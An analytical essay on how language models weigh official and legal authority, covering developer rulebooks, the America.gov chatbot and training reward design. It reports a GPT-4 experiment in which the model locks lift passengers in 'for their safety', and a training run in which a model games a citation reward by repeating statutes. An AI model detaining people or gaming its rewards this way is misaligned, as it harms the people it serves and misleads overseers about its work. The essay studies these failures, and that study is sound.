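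Six inexpensive language models nevertheless chose a holding in many of these passages, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. All six ran with little or no reasoning, so the larger models that lawyers might use could do better. Demir also tested four systems that give a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They chose a wrong holding in 30% to 61% of the same passages. Jev, the most cautious of the four, had the 30% rate but also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the passages that contained it. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation in a court filing is than an extra search.

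A citation in a model's answer may also have little to do with how the model reached that answer. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, asked four models to reason step by step through 238 questions from Taiwan's bar examination. The models cited statutes without being asked to. In criminal law, 24% to 42% of responses gave the right answer without citing the governing provision, while 15% to 22% cited it and still got the answer wrong.

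Liao then told the models that they could leave out an article number if they were unsure. On the civil-law questions, three of the four models had cited an article in 71% to 90% of responses. After this instruction they cited one in about 5%, and their accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could eliminate wrong options without knowing the statute, and open questions might give a different result. Still, a correct citation is weak evidence that a model has understood what the cited authority settles.

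### The missing test

None of the endorsers in the exam and trivia experiments could make an answer correct by endorsing it. A senior lawyer cannot settle the law as a court can, and a physician's opinion does not change what is wrong with a patient. These endorsers had only evidential authority, so any deference beyond the weight of that evidence was a mistake. The EU acts, the Supreme Court opinions and much of the outdated guidance came from bodies with constitutive authority over what was in force. The experiments that used them varied the text, the date or the difficulty of the reading. Neither they nor the experiment with damaged registers of internet standards varied whether the authority had the power to settle the question. GPT followed precedent in Posner and Saran's simulated cases, but a model that trusts whatever looks official would have done the same.

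A test of whether models can tell when an authority's word helps make an answer correct should combine each kind of authority with each kind of question. The test could use an imaginary country's law, so that models can't answer from memory. Suppose a statute there bans motor vehicles from parks, and a parent asks about a child's pedal tricycle, which the statute does not cover on any ordinary reading. In some prompts, the country's supreme court has ruled that pedal tricycles are motor vehicles. In others, no court has ruled, but a law lecturer says that they are. The parent asks either whether the child may ride in the park as the law stands or whether the statute, properly read, bans tricycles. Each prompt also states how often the court or the lecturer reads statutes correctly.

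Suppose the model initially assigns a 5% probability to the statute covering tricycles. The last two columns show the probability it should assign to "tricycles are banned" after the authority's pronouncement. Where the pronouncement is only evidence, that probability comes from Bayes' rule.

| Who has spoken | Question | Right 60% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme court | May my child ride there as the law stands? | Nearly 0% doubt: about 100% | About 100% |
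| Supreme court | Does the statute, properly read, ban tricycles? | 7% | 50% |
| Law lecturer | May my child ride there as the law stands? | 7% | 50% |
| Law lecturer | Does the statute, properly read, ban tricycles? | 7% | 50% |

The authority's record should make no difference in the first row but a great deal of difference in the other three. If the record is 60%, a model that understands the distinction would respond as follows:

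- **Court, status question:** tell the parent that the child may not ride there, cite the ruling, and suggest checking that it is still in force.
- **Court, merits question:** explain that the court has probably misread the statute, although its ruling stands.
- **Lecturer, status question:** tell the parent that the child may probably ride there, and mention that a lecturer disagrees and no court has ruled.
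- **Lecturer, merits question:** give the ordinary reading and explain why the lecturer's view is unconvincing.

A single score can summarise the results. Let D be the share of trials in which the model adopts the authority's answer, using only the prompts with a 60% record. Then

score = [D(court, status) − D(court, merits)] − [D(lecturer, status) − D(lecturer, merits)]

A model that understands the distinction scores close to 1 because it defers only in the first case. A model that always defers or never defers scores 0. Most existing tests of authority bias would rank a model that never defers far above one that always does, even though the model that never defers would send the parent and child into the park illegally.

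The test would need versions from other subjects, or a model could pass by learning to always defer to courts. A medical version could replace the court with a guideline panel and the lecturer with a single physician. In a mathematical version, citing an editor, court or parliament should not change the model's answer on whether 8,051 is prime. Other versions could attribute the tricycle ruling to a foreign court, or add that the supreme court has since overruled it. In both cases the ruling would no longer settle the parent's question and would be, at most, evidence about how to read the statute.

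Researchers could use the same prompts to test whether models represent the distinction internally. They could build one direction from court rulings and another from lecturers' opinions, as Kumar and Chopra did for sources and users, and remove each in turn. If removing the lecturer direction reduced the model's deference to lecturers but did not change its answers about binding rulings, a developer could make the model more sceptical of experts without making it ignore the law.

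## What developers and governments tell models to do with official positions

How far a model defers to an official source depends partly on what its developer has asked of it. In January 2026, Anthropic rewrote *Claude's constitution* as a long essay on the values and judgement it wants its models to have. The company treats the document as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. OpenAI's counterpart for ChatGPT is the Model Spec, first published in 2024 and since issued in several editions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior".

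Each company has constitutive authority over what counts as a correct response from its own model. If Anthropic announced that Claude must answer every question in verse, a prose answer would become a mistake for Claude but not for ChatGPT. The rule would still be silly, because a developer, like Hart's scorer, can settle what its model is required to do and be wrong about what the model should do.

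Anthropic expects that parts of Claude's constitution may look "deeply wrong in retrospect", and it does not want its own mistakes to limit Claude's ethics. In the terms of the *Euthyphro*, Anthropic hopes to approve of Claude's answers because they are good, and does not think its approval makes them good. Anthropic also warns that training is imperfect, so Claude may not behave as the constitution describes. By Anthropic's standard, such a departure is a flaw in the model, just as a browser has a bug if it departs from the HTML specification.

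### What the two rulebooks ask for

Anthropic wants Claude's confidence in a claim to match the evidence and reasoning, even when the result is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This rule is about how much weight official positions carry as evidence. It does not tell Claude to ignore agencies on status questions, where an agency's word helps make the answer correct. If a user asks what a health agency recommends, the agency's announcement is the best possible evidence, and a well-calibrated answer will follow it.

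OpenAI approaches official positions through the reliability of sources. In the "Seek the truth together" section of the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, it asks the model to take an objective point of view, describe the significant positions on a disputed topic, and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and factual support. The model should also express uncertainty when it matters. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a model that hedges everything would do worse on each question it could have answered correctly with confidence.

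Both companies warn against false balance. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with very different politics, and asks it not to volunteer opinions on questions such as the ethics of abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people dislike the answer. OpenAI connects its policy to freedom of inquiry. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which accompanied the February 2025 edition, OpenAI promised that users could explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions".

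The companies differ more on law. OpenAI's Model Spec flatly prohibits the model from engaging in illegal activity. Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to the rule of law and to follow relevant laws as a conscientious professional would, but also wants Claude's conscience to serve as a backstop in case the law permits something terrible or changes for the worse. OpenAI's rule makes the model's behaviour easier to predict, while Anthropic's approach is safer under a bad government, provided that the model can recognise one.

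### Who has the last word

OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, describes this as a five-level "deontological chain of command", meaning the model's duties depend on rank and not on a calculation of consequences. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from the company that builds a product on the model, then the user's, and then default guidelines that any of them can change. Text the model merely reads, such as a web page or an attached file, has no authority.

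Under that last provision, a page on a government website can be excellent evidence about the tax deadline, but if it also said "AI systems must recommend this programme", the model would have no duty to obey. A statute with the same wording might bind OpenAI, which would then have to decide how to instruct the model. The chain of command determines whose instructions the model should follow, but not how much it should believe what it reads.

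When the constitution is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document "the most coherent version of itself", taking account of the text, the company's explanations, and Claude's understanding of the company's wider intentions. Dworkin recommended much the same method to judges. OpenAI relies more on an instruction's rank and evident purpose. If two of its highest-ranking rules conflict, the model should by default do nothing.

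Anthropic does keep the final say on one subject, the oversight and correction of its models. Claude may object and may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it must not lie or sabotage to escape the company's control. Anthropic says it has this priority because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because of any "special virtue or wisdom" of its own. It is therefore claiming constitutive authority rather than a better record of being right.

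### One question under both rulebooks

On 19 November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The new text calls that claim not evidence-based, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) attacked the new text. Suppose a parent asked a chatbot the day after the change whether vaccines cause autism.

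The research had not changed overnight. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on 657,461 Danish children, about 1% of whom were diagnosed with autism. Children who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). At the top of that range, the vaccine would add about two diagnoses per 10,000 children. A 2025 Danish study by Andersson and colleagues covered about 1.2 million children and found no rise in autism with the amount of aluminium they had received from vaccines.

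So the CDC's sentence is true in a weak sense, because no study can rule out an effect too small to detect, whether for vaccines or for an ordinary food such as bananas. As advice to a parent it is misleading, since it treats the lack of absolute proof as a reason for doubt. Later events did not justify it. In August 2026, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own closed-door research had yet to produce evidence of a link, although President Trump had publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. The same month, in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found false and misleading claims among Kennedy's statements on the subject.

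Under Anthropic's rule, the answer is fairly clear. Claude should tell the parent that large studies have found no link, and that the CDC changed its page without new evidence to support the change. OpenAI's rule should lead to the same answer, but it adds a step where the model could go wrong, which is judging whether a source is reliable. For decades the CDC was the standard example of a reliable source on vaccines. A model that judged reliability by the CDC's name instead of looking at the studies would now present a live controversy. If the parent had instead asked what the CDC's position was, the model should report the new text accurately under both rules.

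Neither text guarantees how a model will behave, and applying a rule as general as "match the evidence" takes a good deal of judgment.

### Five models read fifty-six rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far a model can take a general rule. The researchers told GPT-4 it was a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a government order to stay indoors. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

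The model was wrong about authority as well as harm. A passenger's remark is only evidence that an order exists, and even a real order to stay indoors would not have given a lift the authority to detain anyone.

He and colleagues measured the problem using 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of short principles that the company has since replaced. They asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, about recognising universal equality and wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

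The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges thinks that a reply complies, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. A panel of five that divides 4 to 1 has an entropy of 0.72.

Courts limit this kind of disagreement with canons of interpretation, conventions about how to read a text. The researchers modelled 12 instructions to the judge on these canons. One was to read the rule narrowly, as textualist judges do, and another was to read it broadly in the light of its purpose. Without a canon, all five models leaned towards broad readings, to degrees that varied by rule. The team then tested the five most disputed rules over 5,000 conversations, giving the whole panel the same canon each time. On each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly the highest when the panel had no canon.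 For some rules, most of the canons reduced disagreement, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other legal method was to rewrite the rule, as an agency does when it issues regulations under a vague statute. A single model, Qwen2.5 32B, read each rule once under each of the 12 canons, and a smaller model proposed new wordings to make the 12 readings agree. The team tested five rules, again on 5,000 conversations.

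| The reply must, originally | The reply must, after revision | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and certain other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, religion and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
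| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For comparison, entropy is about 0.41 when 11 of 12 readings agree, so even the worst of these rules usually had a clear majority reading.

The drop is large, but part of it comes from making the rules easier to satisfy. Readers can disagree about whether a soup recipe meets a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture, but nobody thinks the recipe condones torture. The first revision removed the disagreement by removing that duty. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change of meaning. There is none for the soup recipe, but there may be one when a user asks for arguments in favour of torture. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee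 that a rule still means what its author intended.

Some of the original disagreement may also come from how the researchers reworded the rules for the experiment. In its 2023 rules, Anthropic asked a model to choose whichever of two replies *most* supported freedom or equality. The researchers turned these comparisons into absolute requirements on a single reply. It is easier to judge which of two replies is more respectful of equality than whether a soup recipe "clearly recognizes" it.

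Still, an appeal court can choose between two trial judges' conflicting readings of a statute, whereas when a developer uses a model to apply a rulebook during training, the model's reading takes effect at once and there is usually no appeal. A canon of interpretation can make these readings uniform, but someone has to choose which canon to use.

Other institutions have begun to write their own constitutions for AI models. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and runs a news agency, trained its Thomson models from Alibaba's open Qwen models. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes custom constitutions as one part of an organisation's control over its AI. A related model, Snowdon, is the larger Qwen model retrained mainly to change its values. Its political neutrality score rose from 51.5% to 85.3%, but its robustness score fell from 66.7% to 42.2%. An institution that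 writes its own constitution can decide what the model should do, but it also has to check what else the training changed.

### Truthfulness as a term of a contract

Governments can influence models by buying them. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that set two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless a user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

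The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued guidance that December telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies must also obtain basic documents from the seller, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report answers that break the principles. A seller can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing how it has instructed the model.

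The truth-seeking principle describes a good answer well and resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI already ask for, but it is hard to apply. Suppose an agency complains that a model contradicts the CDC on autism. An official, and eventually a court, can settle whether the seller has broken its contract, but not whether vaccines cause autism. A seller with a large contract at stake may adjust the model to whatever it thinks the official believes, without waiting for a ruling.

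The neutrality principle is also difficult to apply because the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as examples of ideological ideas. Whether employers treat otherwise identical applications differently depending on the applicant's name is a factual question, and researchers have studied it by sending out such applications. A model that reported the results accurately would follow the first principle, but a hostile reader could accuse it of violating the second.

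### A chatbot that answers only from official sources

The US government now also runs its own chatbot. On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, which *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes as turning "29,000 websites into one". *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it answers questions about benefits, forms, fees, deadlines and eligibility, and that people should be able to apply through it from 2027. At the launch, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to connect many of their services to the site, according to *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026). The chatbot was built with the help of Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026), so neither Claude's constitution nor the Model Spec governs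 its answers.

Most of these are status questions, for which official sources are the right place to look. But the site also takes questions about health and history. On its first day, the chatbot told a user who asked about fraud in the 2020 presidential election that official federal assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. The president has long claimed that fraud did change it. By the next day, the chatbot answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found that some users got answers and others got refusals. It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings.

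The refusal is odd because who won is largely a status question. The states certified their results, Congress counted 306 electoral votes for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump, and Biden took office. Whether fraud affected the vote is a factual question, and an official assessment is evidence about it. The site had official sources on both questions.

The first day's answers show that official sources can contradict the president. A government's records come from many agencies over many years, and they can embarrass whoever is in power. The Straits Times reported that even after the election answers stopped, the chatbot used Bureau of Labor Statistics data to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. But the second day shows that an inconvenient answer can be removed without anyone falsifying a record or publishing a false statement.

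Health is harder for such a site because the official sources on it have changed. Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent, asked America.gov 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026). It got some right and some wrong. The site advertises "simple answers only from official government sources", and Gounder notes that its health answers cite agencies under Kennedy's control. A chatbot that relies on the CDC's page about autism can't be more accurate on the subject than that page, unless it also draws on older or better official documents.

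On the day the White House launched a chatbot that answers only from official advice, Kennedy told a health conference that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by giving them a second opinion better informed than any doctor's. *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) reports that he also said officials would never again be able to dominate people by telling them to trust the experts. The cancer specialist Zeke Emanuel replied that AI aggregates the medical literature, so people who use it are getting medical expertise. Emanuel's point is sound, though it applies less well to a chatbot limited to what officials have published.

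### An official answer with no official standing

Even on status questions, an official chatbot can only report the rule. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him a rule that Congress had already replaced, and he lost six months of payments because he earned too much under the new one. The Supreme Court held that bad advice from an official could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised.

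If America.gov gave him the same answer today, he would probably be no better off. Anyone who plans to rely on such an answer needs the text of the rule and its date. The Government of Canada (2025) labels its chatbot's replies as information only, not official advice. That label is less reassuring than America.gov's promise but describes the legal position better. In Britain, GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced a chatbot inside the government's app in May.

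### Three policies

The rulebooks and America.gov suggest three policies a developer could adopt. A model could follow official sources on everything, follow the evidence alone, or follow the authority on status questions and the evidence on merits questions.

Telling a model to follow official sources works best for taxes, benefits and permits, where the official rule is what the user needs. Anyone can check the model's answer against the source, and the policy stops a private company from substituting its opinions for those of an accountable government. On factual questions, it lets users benefit from expertise and data that no chatbot company has.

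Restricting a chatbot to official publications fails worst when the agency is wrong and the stakes are high. In July 2015 a spokesman for Michigan's environmental agency said that anyone worried about lead in the city of Flint's drinking water could relax. The state had left two high readings out of its calculation, which kept the official figure below the federal action level. Outside scientists and a local paediatrician showed that the lead problem was real, and the state conceded this in the autumn. A chatbot restricted to the state's publications would have told parents that summer to keep using the water.

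A chatbot also has a much wider reach than a spokesman. If every major model followed the same agency, whoever controlled the agency's website could change all their answers in an afternoon, and a parent who asked a second model would get the same answer. If three models each got 5% of questions wrong and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on about one question in 8,000. If all three copied one agency with the same error rate, they would be wrong together on one question in 20. Real models share much of their training data, so their errors are far from independent, but making them all rely on a single page would remove what independence they have.

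A policy of **following the evidence alone** does well in those cases. It would have given the right answer on autism on 20 November 2025, and might have done so in Flint as soon as the outside test results came out. It also encourages users to look at the reasons for a claim rather than who issued it.

This approach works very badly for status questions. In early 2024, a model following it and convinced that the Supreme Court had wrongly decided *Chevron* would have told a trial judge to ignore a binding precedent. The approach can also do harm on merits questions if the model overrates its own judgement. Suppose a model rejects 80% of an agency's false statements but also 5% of its true ones. The table compares this model with one that accepts everything the agency says.

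| Share of the agency's statements that are false | Wrong answers if the model follows the agency | Wrong answers if it uses its own judgement | Share of its disagreements in which it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5.3% | 25% |
| 6% | 6% | 5.9% | 51% |
| 30% | 30% | 9.5% | 87% |

With a good agency, the model catches most of the agency's mistakes but is still wrong in three of every four disagreements. Because most of the agency's statements are true, the model wrongly rejects more true statements than it catches false ones. When the agency is captured, the same model is right in nearly nine of every ten disagreements. The two policies do equally well when about 6% of the agency's statements are false.

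These rates are invented, but they show that whether a model should contradict an agency depends on how reliable the agency currently is on that subject and how often the model raises false alarms. A model cannot infer either figure from its own confidence. "The evidence" should include the agency's statement, weighted by the agency's record, so a sensible version of this policy will side with a reliable agency most of the time.

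One policy is for the model to treat what an authority says and whether it is right as separate questions. The model tells the parent what the CDC's page now states, then what the studies found. It tells a taxpayer what the tax authority requires and mentions a serious legal argument against the requirement, without suggesting that the taxpayer may act as if the argument had already succeeded. A captured agency would still control the model's answer about what the agency recommends, as it should, but would have much less control over the answer about whether the agency's claims are true.

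The policy depends on telling the questions apart. "Is the water safe?" could mean that it meets the legal limit or that it won't hurt a baby. In Flint, the official answer about the legal limit was wrong because the state had miscalculated, and a model that used the limit to answer whether the water would hurt a baby would have repeated the worst failure of following official sources. A model can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A landlord who asks "Can I keep the deposit?" needs to know the law in force, and may lose in court if the model instead explains what would be fair.

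An agency could also exploit the distinction by presenting a factual claim as a definition. If a health department defined "safe" as "approved by this department", a model that treated "safe" as a status word would let the department decide whether a product is harmful as well as whether it is approved. A model can guard against this by stating separately that the department has approved the product and what rate of side effects the trials found.

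When the question is ambiguous, giving both answers usually adds only a sentence, but in an emergency it can do harm. If officials order people to leave a valley before a flood, a resident who reads that the order is in force but that the evidence about their street is mixed may stay. The case for pre-emption is strongest here, because the order works only if most people follow it without reconsidering whether to leave. The model should therefore put the order first and keep any doubts about the forecast short.

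On merits questions, the policy still carries the risk shown in the table. Even a model that separates the questions perfectly can judge evidence poorly, so the developer has to decide how strong the case against an agency must be before the model contradicts it. A high bar is sensible for an agency with a good record and a normal process. When an agency has changed its position without new research, as the CDC did on autism, a model can detect this without relying on its own reading of the biology, by comparing the new statement with the agency's earlier ones and with what other countries' agencies still advise.

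## Training rewards that separate the two kinds of authority

Developers can write rules that tell a model to treat status and merits questions differently, but the model's behaviour also depends on which answers earned a reward in training. For factual questions, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right. That can teach a model to defer wherever deference tends to earn a reward, without teaching it to recognise when an authority has the power to settle the question.

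### What right answers alone can teach

Suppose a developer trains a model on legal questions that each cite an authority's answer. The authority is right on 90% of them, and the model is right on 80% if it ignores the authority. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Always deferring earns 0.90 on average and never deferring earns 0.80, so training pushes the model towards always deferring.

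The developer then adds mathematics questions on which the cited authority is right only half the time, while the model alone is still right on 80%. If m is the share of mathematics questions, the expected rewards are:

- always defer: 0.9(1 − m) + 0.5m = 0.9 − 0.4m
- never defer: 0.8
- defer only in law: 0.9(1 − m) + 0.8m = 0.9 − 0.1m

| Share of mathematics questions | Always defer | Never defer | Defer only in law |
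|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The best policy now depends on the domain. But the advantage of deferring only in law over always deferring is just 0.3m, where m is the fraction of questions that are mathematical. If m is 2%, the advantage is 0.006, which noise in training could easily hide.

Learning to defer on every legal question would also be a mistake. Suppose every legal question in training cites a supreme court. Half are about what the law now requires, and the court's valid ruling is always right on these. The other half are about how the statute is best read, and the court is right on 60% of them. The model alone is right on 80% of each half. Always deferring to the court earns an average reward of 0.80, and so does never deferring. Deferring only on what the law now requires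 earns 0.90. Because the subject and the court are the same in both halves, the model can earn the extra 0.10 only by distinguishing the two kinds of question. A training set that doesn't include both kinds for the same subject and court wouldn't reward the model for making that distinction.

The training method can make a bad habit permanent. Several of the systems described below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the method compares their rewards:

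advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. A model that has learned to defer almost every time will repeat the authority's answer in every attempt. When the authority is wrong, all the attempts earn 0, so the questions that could correct the habit no longer change the model.

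### A reward for each kind of question

In mathematics, a proof checker can supply the reward:

R(maths) = 1 if the checker accepts a proof of the approved statement, and 0 otherwise.

The proof checker assigns the label, although people must first approve the formal statement. The reward formula has no term for who endorses the theorem, so a model earns no reward for agreeing with a famous professor.

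For a status question, the reward needs a date d and a place p:

R(status) = 1 if the answer matches the rule in force in p on d, and 0 otherwise.

A rule is in force on date d if it took effect on or before d and had not yet lost its force. The labels come from a dated record of what the authority did, such as a database with the start and end dates of each version of a statute. This reward does not depend on whether the rule is wise.

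Merits questions are harder to label. Some have outcomes that people can observe later. In these cases the model can state a probability q, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

R(outcome) = 1 − (q − y)²

Suppose that in 2017 one model gave a 90% chance that large trials would confirm a clear net benefit from daily aspirin for people in their fifties, in line with the official guideline, and another gave 60%. The trials did not confirm it, so the first forecast earns 0.19 and the second 0.64. A lucky guess can earn a high reward on one question, but over many questions this reward favours honest forecasts. If the event's real chance is c and the model's forecast is q, the expected reward is 1 − c(1 − c) − (q − c)², which is highest when q equals c.

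Other merits questions, such as whether a court read a statute well, never have a clear outcome. Graders then have to score how well the answer handles the evidence, including whether it gives an authority's opinion the weight its record deserves. With scores g₁ to g_K on K criteria, one possible reward is

R(graded) = (g₁ × g₂ × … × g_K)^(1/K)

This is a geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used for legal reasoning and drafting when they trained Thomson Reuters' Thomson models. Each criterion is scored from 1 to 7. An answer with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 has an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3, so fluent writing can't fully make up for a serious weakness. A language model graded the answers, and Chen and colleagues left factual correctness to other rewards because a judge that can't look anything up can't reliably verify it.

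If a question could be of either kind, a developer can score what the answer says about status separately from what it says about the merits. In a single score, a good account of the evidence could hide a mistake about what is in force.

### A search agent that looks up the date

*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the status reward in an experiment on Chinese law. The same facts can lead to opposite answers about probation under the 2009 and 2023 versions of one article of the Criminal Law. The models recited versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, better than older or newer ones.

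The researchers trained a small search agent, LegalSearch-R1, on 3,584 questions, of which 2,104 mentioned a specific year. For one of the seven tasks, law students collected provisions that had changed substantially across 13 amended versions of Chinese codes between 2000 and 2025. The agent then had to recite an article as it stood in a given year. Its reward was 1 if its text matched the right version almost exactly (a score of at least 0.95 on a standard measure of overlap) and 0 otherwise. The agent could search the web and a database of 16 major statutes, with the dates when each version of each article was in force.

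The table compares it with DeepPlanner, the best rival search agent of the same size, and with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model without search tools.

| Task | LegalSearch-R1 | DeepPlanner | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting the version in force | 96.7 | 54.0 | 63.3 |
| Average of the other six tasks | 49.1 | 36.7 | 48.4 |
| Predicting the prison term (one of the six) | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

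Much of the large gain in recitation comes from the database, since an agent that finds the right version only has to copy it. Fan and colleagues also credit the database. When they trained a version of the agent without it, the average training reward levelled off at 0.47 instead of 0.56.

The agent's searches are better evidence of learning. Over 112 training steps, the number of searches that mentioned a date rose from about 100 to over 250, although the training did not directly reward mentioning dates. In the final tests, LegalSearch-R1 made 502 such searches, against 97 to 227 for the rival agents. Fan and colleagues attribute this gap entirely to reinforcement learning, but the rivals also trained on the same legal data. The database probably helped too, because adding a date to a search is more useful when the search tool can filter by date.

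In one inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the agent found on the web that China's 2021 Civil Code had changed the priority of notarised wills. It then retrieved the older Inheritance Law, under which a recorded will could not override a notarised one, and answered correctly. The comparison models applied the current code and got the opposite answer.

The database contains statutes but no court rulings, and the experiment did not pair questions about what a statute required with questions about whether it was a good law. The agent learned to find the rule in force on a given date, but it may not have learned to recognize when that rule doesn't settle the question.

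### Turning statutes into programs

Heydari and Leowald propose a legal counterpart to the proof checker. A language model would translate a statute into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. Catala represents a provision as a general rule with exceptions. If one exception applies, it displaces the rule. If two apply, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the rule nor any exception applies, it reports a gap. A small, separate program would check the translation. A translation that is well formed and passes its tests would earn full marks, a well-formed one that fails a test would earn partial credit, and any other would earn nothing.

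This suits *computable* questions, where the answer follows mechanically from the rule and the facts. Under German law, a one-month period that starts with an event on 31 January ends on the last day of February. If that is a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. In 2026, 28 February was a Saturday, so the deadline was Monday 2 March. A program can work this out for any date and prove that no deadline falls before the event that triggered it.

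For *open-textured* questions, which require judgment, the checker could verify only the structure of the argument. US courts use five factors to decide whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The checker could require an analysis to address all five in the right order, with reasons, but it couldn't determine whether growing marijuana at home for medical use is "economic in nature". The Supreme Court effectively settled that question in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). A constitutive authority can thus make an open-textured question computable with a single decision, so the training label for such a question needs a date.

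Heydari and Leowald's split differs from the one between status and merits questions. Whether an ambulance may enter the park is a status question even if no court has settled it, and a checker that returned "not settled" would answer it correctly. The fairness of a tax rule is a merits question, even if the tax is easy to compute.

Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested this proposal against other systems. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of its code was syntactically valid, but valid code can encode the wrong rule. They acknowledge this and would use worked examples from legal commentary to catch such errors. Even so, they call the reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense", which seems too strong. The model writes the program that the checker tests, so with too few tests it could earn full reward for the wrong rule, much as a prover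 could substitute an easier theorem. The checker also can't detect whether the legislature has repealed a statute, so a perfect translation of a repealed one would still pass.

### When real citations earn too much

Checking that a cited law exists is easier than checking that an answer applies it properly. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rewarding the easier check in training. They started with a model already trained on legal reasoning and added a reward equal to the share of its statute citations whose name, number and quoted text all matched a real provision.

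| Training | Citation reward | Citations per answer | Score for applying statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 3.2 | 0.667 |
| Citation reward kept throughout | 0.93 | 12.5 | 0.669 |
| Citation reward dropped when it stopped helping | 0.76 | 4.3 | 0.681 |

When the reward was in place throughout training, the model learned to repeat itself. Suppose an answer cites two real statutes and one invented one, earning a reward of 2/3. If it cites one of the real statutes nine more times, the reward rises to 11/12, even though the invented statute is still there. On average, the number of times the model mentioned each correct and relevant statute rose from 1.2 to 4.9.

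Hu and colleagues used one such extra reward at a time, retired it when scores on a separate set of questions stopped improving, and returned to the best earlier version of the model. This prevented most of the repetition. In their main experiment, this method scored 0.779, compared with 0.768 for using no extra rewards and 0.767 for using all six throughout.

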